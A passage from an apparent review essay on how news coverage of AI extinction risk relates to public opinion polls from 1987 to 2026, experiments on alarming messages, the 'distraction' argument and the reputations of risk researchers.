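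Monmouth's poll of January 2023 had found the opposite age pattern, with 46% of people under 35 worried and 61% of those 55 and older. Monmouth recruited people by random telephone sampling, while the other pollster used a panel of volunteers, and the two worded the question differently. Their conflicting results on age are a reason for caution about claims that certain kinds of people fear AI more than others.

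### Harm since 1987, extinction since 2015

According to Our World in Data, "long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare". But in 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether computers with AI would do more good than harm, and Monmouth asked the same question in 2015 and 2023.

| | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Equal harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
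| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Worried about a threat to human existence | – | 44% | 55% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | – | 12% | 35% |

The share of pessimists hardly changed in 36 years, and the three-point rise between 1987 and 2015 could easily be due to chance. Optimists became rarer, and people who expected equal harm and good seem to have replaced most of them. This shift could reflect the coverage of 2010 to 2015, but it could equally reflect any other change in computing in the 28 years between the first two polls. The share of people with no opinion also fell, from about 12% in 1987 to 4% in 2015.

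Worry about extinction rose from 44% to 55% between the two polls, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the increase. The polls' combined margin of error is √(5.7² + 3.1²), or about 6.5 points, and just under 8 if the 2015 margin also needs correcting for weighting. Both figures are smaller than the 11-point rise.

The rise in concern was also specific to extinction. In Monmouth University's polls, the share who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy was 72% in 2015 and 73% in 2023. The share who expected them to damage the quality of life went from 54% to 56%. If people had become more negative about technology in general, these shares would presumably have risen more.

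Growing awareness can't alone explain the rise in worry, although the number of people who had heard a lot about AI almost tripled. If each group in the 2015 table had stayed as worried as it was and only the group sizes had changed, total worry in 2023 would have been about 43%, so worry must have risen within the groups. Monmouth again found similar levels of worry among people who followed AI news closely and people who had heard little or nothing.

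ChatGPT is an obvious rival explanation. Monmouth conducted its interviews two months after ChatGPT's release, and 60% of respondents had heard of such products. Many would have worried more because a machine could suddenly write essays, whatever newspapers had printed about superintelligence. The order of the questions may also have mattered. In 2023 the interviewers asked about ChatGPT, cheating students and a possible federal AI regulator before asking about extinction, while in 2015 they asked about none of these. Coverage had also grown enormously between the two polls, so even if the press did increase worry, the coverage responsible may have been from 2022.

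Monmouth's two measurements can't show when worry rose, but a British series helps. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. By mid-2023, after ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement, the figure was 17%. The series starts too late to show what people thought before the 2010 to 2015 coverage. But if only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, that coverage can't have raised the figure by more than five points.

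Answers to another question in the same series shifted earlier. The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 17 points between 2016 and 2022, and by another 20 in the following year, to 64%. People apparently thought the threat was worth planning for well before many of them ranked it among the most likely causes of human extinction.

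### Same year, different answers

In March 2016, Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 36% of the public believed that AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival and 60% thought robots and AI would lead to fewer jobs within ten years. YouGov carried out that survey as well, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). In a single year, YouGov found that either 36% or 5% of Britons feared AI, depending on the question. The two results are compatible, because someone may think AI is a threat and still consider nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely to kill everyone.

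An American poll from that February, CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), put a mix of joking and serious questions to 1,021 adults. One question offered a choice of places to hide from a robot army, and 3% picked Stephen Hawking's house. On the serious questions, 53% called the quest to advance AI important and 15% called it dangerous. Asked to choose whether human or artificial intelligence was the greater threat to humanity, 30% chose artificial intelligence. Only one question touched on the argument that Bostrom and others were making. Most people liked the idea of an off button on every AI device, but 15% thought it pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on.

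Pollsters get agreement more easily when they supply the statement. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) includes a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, a statement close to Musk's remark of 2014. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, instead asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and estimated that 4% would choose AI. Because the questions differed, these results don't show that fear of AI collapsed between the two polls.

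Estimates of probability are just as unstable. In a March 2023 Public First poll listed by AI Impacts, the median American put the risk of extinction from advanced AI within a century at 1%. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked for the probability by 2100, and the median was 15%. The question format is a more likely reason for the difference than the Center for AI Safety's statement, which appeared between the two polls. Public First gave people six options, and 1% was the third-lowest.

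The choice of answers also affects how much worry a poll records. In April 2023, YouGov offered two worried answers and two unworried ones, and 46% of respondents chose a worried one. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, offered "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned. Three of those four answers counted as concern, and 76% of respondents chose one of the three.

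In its first poll that month, of 20,810 adults, YouGov asked about machines overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI research before it mentioned extinction, and critics complained that this had frightened people. To check the result, YouGov ran a second poll in which it rearranged the questions, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Concern was again 46%. This suggests that question order had little effect, and it weakens the suspicion that the questions about ChatGPT produced Monmouth's 2023 figure.

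The answers to the second poll were inconsistent. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% later said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would bring it about. Anyone worried about extinction by nuclear war is worried about extinction, so the answers make no sense as beliefs about risk. Naming a cause apparently makes people picture it and report more concern. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion, which suggests that people can say they are "somewhat concerned" when they are barely worried.

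"Concern" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it asked people how much they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all.

The way a poll describes AI also affects the answers. In 2023, Monmouth told people that AI is sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine hostile machines, though its own poll had also offered more answers to choose from. Like the film pictures, the phrase suggests a machine with a will of its own, so Monmouth may have measured reactions to that image along with opinions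 of AI.

### Polls from 2024 to 2026

The best guide to recent changes is YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race, which has kept much the same wording. Concern among Americans fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Chatbots mostly stayed in the news while concern fell, so worry doesn't simply grow with the number of stories. It may depend more on recent warnings. Similarly, people saw less risk in genetically modified food once reporting on it declined.

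In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned, accusing the companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. Both warnings came from inside the industry, unlike those of the prestigious commentators of 2014.

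At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. Of the recent poll questions, this is the closest to the one Monmouth asked in 2023, when 55% were worried and 25% very worried. A gap this large probably reflects some real increase, but "concerned" is milder than "worried", and "could potentially" covers almost any possibility. Quinnipiac also had no result from before the warnings for comparison.

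Quinnipiac did have an earlier figure for everyday harm. In its March 2026 poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the wave of extinction warnings, the share was 53%. The increase therefore came before the warnings, and the share did not rise further after them.

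Concern now also differs by politics. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Exposure to warnings alone should have raised concern in both groups, unless only liberals saw them. Political identity seems to be one of the filters in the amplification framework, though there was almost no sign of this in 2023.

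The large majorities also depend on wording. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, cited by SmarterArticles, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Eight months later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely.

### Extinction against other worries

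When people choose from a list of possible causes of extinction, AI usually ranks in the middle or lower. YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August to choose up to three, and 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. The share choosing robots or AI was almost identical in Britain in 2023.

Extinction also ranks below more ordinary worries about technology. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on personal privacy. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, which was about AI specifically, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, compared with 16% for extinction. In the August survey, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. These rankings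 resemble recent news coverage, in which existential risk took up a small share of the articles about AI's harms, but both may reflect what AI systems actually do.

People who fear AI agents often fear people misusing AI more. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, a category that includes the perverse optimizer and most of the film robots.

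Believing that AI will cause human extinction has had little effect on how people rank political issues. In the survey that Jain describes, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but did not put it in their top two. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until AI affects their own lives. The earlier Rethink Priorities survey partly supports this, because people's daily worry about AI was more closely related to whether they expected it to do more harm than good overall than to whether they thought it might cause extinction.

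## Experiments on the effects of alarming messages

Monmouth's polls couldn't separate the effect of alarming coverage from the effects of education and other differences between people who had heard a lot about AI and people who hadn't. An experiment can, because researchers randomly assign some people to read an alarming message and others to read something else or nothing. The groups should then be similar on average in education, age, temperament and taste in films. If their answers differ, either the message or chance caused the difference, and the researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

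The experiments described here date from 2018 onwards. Researchers cannot repeat the original exposure, so they test messages like those of 2010 to 2015. By 2018 almost everyone had seen a killer robot in a film and many people had heard Hawking's warning, so even a control group that reads nothing already knows the idea. These experiments therefore measure the effect of one more warning. People who had heard nothing about AI might have reacted more strongly to a first warning, or they might have ignored it.

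### A sentence and a picture

The thesis in which Obozintsev counted frames in the news also included an early experiment. Each of 176 students read one of four edited versions of a real New York Times article about gadgets that recognise emotions. The social progress version described benefits for doctors and nutritionists. The Pandora's box version described insurers who raise their fees when customers seem depressed and employers who reprimand bored staff. A third version included both passages and a fourth included neither. The students' emotions and opinions hardly differed between versions, except that the version with both passages made them more hopeful and enthusiastic. But with about 44 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate effect, and the alarming version was about privacy, not extinction.

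Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a message much closer to the warnings of 2014. In March 2020 they ran an experiment in a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults. Everyone first read a definition of AI from Monmouth's 2015 poll, including the phrase about computers "being able to think for themselves". One group then read that, according to some, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read that, according to some, AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity", which is nearly what Hawking told the BBC. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

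Participants then answered three questions about developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support), with 2 being neutral.

| Text | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |
| Neither | 469 | 2.50 |
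| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |

Neither sentence produced a significant difference from the group that read no sentence. The only statistically significant gap was between the two one-sided groups, and it was small, at 0.18 points. Bingaman and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) of 0.17, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the alarming one about 55% of the time. On average, even people who had just read about the end of humanity leaned slightly towards supporting AI. However, the score doesn't measure fear, and a person could become more worried about extinction and still want the research to continue.

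Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Some people saw no picture, some saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and some saw friendly personal robots. The rest saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 superhero film. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who had read the hopeful sentence and seen the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among people who had read the alarming sentence and seen the film villains.

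Much of that gap of nearly half a point could be due to chance. Four texts and four sets of pictures make sixteen combinations, with about 120 people in each. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of the sixteen averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points. Still, the overall test for an interaction between text and pictures was significant, and the highest and lowest averages were where one would expect if matching words and pictures reinforce each other.

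Erik Sofge and Scott Alexander disagreed over whether pictures of film robots alarm readers or make the danger seem unserious, and this result slightly favours Sofge. If the Terminator had made readers dismiss the warning, the two together should have lowered support for AI less than the warning alone, and that does not seem to have happened. However, asking people whether they support AI is an indirect way to find out whether they take a danger seriously.

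### Whole articles

A larger American experiment, from May 2024, used mock news articles, which resemble real coverage more closely than a single sentence does. Researchers wrote two articles of just over 400 words each. One described AI's benefits as better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same subjects negatively, with warnings, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

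The articles had much larger effects than a single sentence did. On a seven-point scale, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, and the positive one raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, reduced trust in science to solve problems, and made people keener for scientists to understand the dangers before releasing more AI. The positive article changed none of these three. But *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation.

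The study's design may account for part of these effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so it kept 1,330 people while the other two groups had only 829 and 877. If impatient people also have different views on AI, the groups were no longer comparable. Comparing the two article groups is more reliable because the same rule applied to both, and their expectations of AI's impact differed by 1.2 points. The effects may also be larger because the main questions covered the same subjects as the articles people had just read. The experiment shows that a full article can change opinions of AI, but the negative article was mostly about everyday harms, so it doesn't show that a story about extinction would do the same.

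### The distraction argument

Many critics of existential-risk coverage worry mainly that it frightens people about the wrong thing. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so attention to superintelligence can displace attention to problems such as biased hiring software. Extinction also attracts attention more easily because it is dramatic and easy to illustrate, while someone whom a biased program turns down for a job may never find out why. The subject may also suit technology companies, which face fewer questions about the products they already sell when the debate is about future machines.

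In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similar concerns. One praised the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books but pointed out that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

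On this argument, the public might worry less about present harms, journalists might report them less, and legislators might do less about them. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, voters might care as much as ever about faked videos while a parliamentary committee spends its year on machines escaping human control. The House of Lords was concerned about legislators when it warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

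Critics often say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument, which holds only if the talk caused the hype. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and that rapid development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did cause the hype, more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms.

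### Testing it on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

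Participants in each experiment, except for a control group, saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about existential risk, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

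If the distraction argument is right about the public, headlines about existential risk should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how much those headlines changed ratings, in points on the scale.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
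| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

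The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This is the best direct evidence that alarming messages about extinction raise its perceived risk, though the effect was weaker on the ten-point scale. Six of the seven effects on concern about immediate harms were positive, whereas distraction from those harms would have produced negative effects, but only one of the six was significant after adjustment.

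The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed the threshold. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Judging from the p-values, chance would not easily explain the difference between the two results. They may differ because the second experiment included Britons, or because its participants each rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The third experiment is the better guide to Americans, and its results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

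Whichever headlines they had seen, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. In the third experiment, they expected the two kinds of harm to have roughly equal impact, even though one kind included catastrophe for humanity. As in YouGov's polls, these ratings seem to be a rough expression of concern rather than a considered judgement.

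The ratings also don't capture the limited attention on which the distraction argument depends, because a person can give every danger an eight. Asking people to rank the dangers, or to choose one petition to sign, would be a stricter test. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in the earlier experiments, but based their published test of the argument on the ratings.

Hoes described the result cautiously in a statement from the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments support that stronger claim only for the public, and only for the few minutes after people read headlines.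 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction and treats effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

The closest evidence on journalists is that only a small share of recent articles about AI's harms mentions existential risk. The rest discuss other harms, but nobody knows what the same journalists would have written if existential risk had never come up.

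### From concern to action

Making people more worried doesn't necessarily lead them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen random sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

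Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want the public to demand regulation of AI. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier research had already pointed to jobs and relationships as promising themes, so the team had some stake in this result. But they also believe the existential risk is real and say early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last.

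Their method ranks messages against each other, so a last place means only that people found the others more compelling, not that the message had no effect or put people off. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone's opinion changed or whether anyone signed anything. With three messages per theme, a single poor one can lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. According to the paper's summary, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

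Their explanation of the result is more speculative. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that this applies to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war and influenced opinion and policy. They answer that Hiroshima and the Second World War were still within living memory. That may be right, but it means reminders of mass death don't always make people turn away.

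### Repetition, competing messages and time

A newspaper reader in 2014 might have seen dozens of stories about AI, more of them hopeful than alarming. One sentence in a survey can't reproduce that exposure. Researchers also can't estimate the total effect by multiplying the small effect of one message by the number of articles, because repeated warnings may add up or readers may stop noticing them.

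*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on long-term exposure. Six months after the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, the researchers interviewed 1,205 of its participants again. In the first interview, participants had said how often they followed technology news. After the researchers allowed for education, politics and other differences, people who followed it nearly every day became more favourable to AI over the six months than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 4.

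Brewer and colleagues explain this with the "loudness hypothesis", which holds that the more frequent of two competing frames tends to have more influence. In 114 American news stories from the same months, they found the social progress frame in 55% and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. If AI coverage from 2010 to 2015 had a similar balance, as counts of New York Times coverage suggest, regular readers could have become more positive about AI even as they read more warnings. That would fit Monmouth's finding that people who had heard a lot were no more worried than the rest.

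The panel study is weaker evidence than an experiment because the researchers didn't choose who followed the news. People who read about technology every day may like new gadgets anyway. Interviewing the same people twice rules out the possibility that regular readers only started out more favourable, but their opinions could still have changed faster for reasons unrelated to the news.

Coverage was also only one influence on what people thought. When Brewer and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% of people gave an answer that fitted the Pandora's box frame and 9% gave one that fitted social progress, whereas the social progress frame was more common in the news. Only 56 of the 1,936 people mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Conversation seems to have mattered as well. Among people who often watched science fiction, those who regularly talked about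 technology had a predicted attitude score of 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suspect that frightening films make better conversation than reassuring ones. If so, friends were acting as amplification stations. But this interaction between viewing and conversation, together with two similar ones, explained less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes.

People who read competing messages seem to end up with opinions near the middle. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read both sentences scored 2.55, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that read only one. Many articles from 2010 to 2015 similarly put an alarming headline above a more balanced report, so people who read to the end may have formed a different impression from those who saw only the headline.

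None of the experiments measured how long the effect of an alarming message lasts. Bingaman and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after presenting the text. Many of the same people answered again six months later, but Brewer and colleagues used that second interview to study news habits, not to check whether the text still had an effect.

Direct experience of AI may matter more than a recent article. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, neither about extinction. In the first, 862 people read about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Those who read an optimistic version trusted AI 0.43 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a version about its risks. The difference almost disappeared when the article also described the chatbot as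 precise or warm. In the second, 868 people read an optimistic or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot before judging it. By then the article had no significant direct effect on their trust, though people made more fearful by the worrying version trusted the chatbot slightly less. Hardly anyone who read about superintelligence in 2014 could use a chatbot to check the warning for themselves.

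## What the coverage did to researchers' credibility

In a 2012 essay for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, written when the "Terminator centre" headlines were new, Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute in Oxford explained how such coverage comes about. Journalists first look for something that grabs attention, and a staid old university studying wild future threats makes a good contrast. They don't mind if the story seems silly, as long as it isn't dull. They then illustrate it with a familiar image, which for machines gone wrong is the Terminator, even if the researchers have clearly explained that they are worried about something else. Other outlets copy the story or comment on it, distorting it a little more each time. Finally, people, including journalists, form their idea of the subject from these pictures, so the next story starts from the distorted version.

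Sandberg worried that this feeds the "silliness heuristic", the habit of dismissing an idea for its surface features. People may find an idea silly because it sounds absurd, believing it would make no practical difference, low-status people hold it, or discussing it seems harmful or politically hopeless. Only the absurdity has much to do with whether the idea is true. Silliness also spreads by association, as when contamination in one Swiss cheese hurt French cheesemakers. People therefore take researchers who study how AI might fail somewhat less seriously because they associate the subject with film robots.

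Sandberg accepted that people need such a filter. If astronomers disagreed about whether a nearby asteroid would hit the earth, most people would happily pay them to find out, but nobody should pay for research into the danger of demon summoning. He thought that many people put AI in the same category as demon summoning. He objected that they did so by intuition, which comes from past experience and is unreliable about things that have never happened.

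Researchers could try to avoid looking silly, but he saw drawbacks in every method:

- They could be boring. A phrase like "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would keep the tabloids away, but the public and grant-making bodies would ignore it too.
- They could talk only to important people. But education and status don't protect anyone from the heuristic, and important people are often more afraid of looking foolish.
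- They could play down everything radical. They would then be avoiding the unexpected ideas that make research valuable, and would soon spend their time trying to silence colleagues who mentioned them.
- They could build up slowly from one sensible claim to the next. Sandberg thought this was perhaps the best method, but it doesn't fit in a sound bite and may take a lifetime.

The essay is an insider's argument without data, but later events fit parts of it. The open letter of January 2015 played down the radical part, superintelligence, by leaving it to an attached document, but several news outlets led with superintelligence anyway.

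### Ridicule and backlash

The coverage could have cost researchers who studied catastrophic risk their credibility, because other academics associated them with science fiction. It could also have harmed mainstream AI researchers, most of whom never mentioned extinction, if alarm turned the public or funders against their whole field.

No study isolates the effect of the coverage on careers, hiring or peer review in either group. A researcher could measure it by sending reviewers the same grant proposal with and without a reference to existential risk, but nobody seems to have tried. The available evidence is less direct. Testimony can show what people feared and why they say they acted as they did, though they may misjudge how others saw them. Published disputes show what researchers were willing to say about one another in public. Surveys can measure how common a belief is, but not whether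 anyone suffered for holding it.

Ridicule was a problem before the headlines. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Martin Rees in spring 2012 that people regarded some of the subjects the two wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said that this was why the project mattered. The press discovered their Cambridge centre only that November, so coverage of it can't have created the bad reputation, though it may have made it worse. The founders hoped the centre would be a "reputational counterweight", using the good name of Cambridge and its supporters to make neglected risks more respectable.

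Price calls the problem a reputation trap. Outsiders avoid a disreputable subject for fear of damaging their own reputations, and the people already working on it can't repair the damage by argument because nobody respectable will listen. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where several researchers, whom the organisers called their mavericks, described their experiences in AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. All of them felt they had met this problem in their own work, so their accounts can't show how common it was.

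Price's main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can occur at about room temperature, which most physicists rejected after laboratories failed to reproduce it in 1989. The example is awkward because a subject can also deserve its bad reputation. Price and his colleagues acknowledged this when they applied for funding, writing that far more fringe proposals have failed than have turned out to be right. They argued that the usual slow sorting of good ideas from bad ones is too risky when the idea concerns a catastrophe.

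### What the mainstream feared

Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, when Hawking's and Musk's warnings peaked. He and Eric Horvitz, a former president, both signed the open letter of January 2015. Later that month, they wrote in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz 2015) that "several luminaries" had been speaking publicly about the threat of AI, and that new technologies naturally bring new anxieties.

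They published a fuller version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They pointed out that the prominent people raising the alarm came mostly from outside computer science. They also thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what was known about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. But they admitted that nobody had explored the possibility formally and in depth, and that systems that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability.

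Dietterich and Horvitz wanted researchers to concentrate on five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, literal obedience, badly managed handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They named literal obedience after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible, for example, might drive at 125 miles per hour and endanger pedestrians. They saw many of the stories about superintelligence as versions of this problem. Dietterich and Horvitz took it seriously as an engineering problem, and proposed building systems that work out what people intend and that stop and ask when unsure, but they doubted that such a literal-minded system would suddenly become superintelligent.

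Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists "must take a leadership role" in addressing the concerns and should keep talking with the public, which suggests that they thought outsiders were leading the discussion. They did not write that AI researchers had lost money or respect because of the coverage. In an accompanying video, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich said that after years of hearing that their work was ridiculous and computers were stupid, AI researchers suddenly faced people who said that computers were getting too smart. He blamed a misused comparison with nuclear physics, as if enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction.

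Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, had been more explicit about a backlash. In a 2013 post quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". He was referring to the periods when AI failed to meet expectations and funders cut research budgets. A frightening article can add to such hype, because it also leads readers to expect enormously capable machines soon. But LeCun was not reacting to Hawking's and Musk's best-known warnings, which came a year later.

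There is little sign that the backlash arrived. Daniela Rus, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had just won $25 million from Toyota to develop a car that would never crash when she told The Week, in *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, that the singularity "rarely comes up". Dietterich gained from the new interest in safety. He was among the recipients when the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the open letter, announced $7 million for 37 research teams, paid for by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). These two cases don't rule out that some researchers lost grants or jobs, but a general collapse in support would have been hard to miss.

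### Closed doors in Puerto Rico

The organisers of the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico excluded the press so that researchers could speak freely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the purpose as "candid and constructive discussions", and Popular Science reported the same reason at the time. Participants also agreed not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission.

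Some participants may have been glad of this, given the programme. One three-hour session was about whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, one of the founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A professor who speculated there about machines escaping control could easily have ended up in a headline above a picture of a robot. When Erik Sofge of Popular Science interviewed Selman, he noticed that a careful scientist can't rule out a distant possibility, and that a reporter can then quote the scientist as giving a warning.

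The ban on reporters doesn't prove that anyone feared ridicule. Confidentiality is common at private meetings, and the guests included founders and senior staff of competing companies, who had commercial reasons to be discreet. The secrecy was also temporary, since by October the institute had published the programme, many of the speakers' slides and a group photograph with names. But in January, the rule protecting researchers from misquotation probably made the first reports worse.

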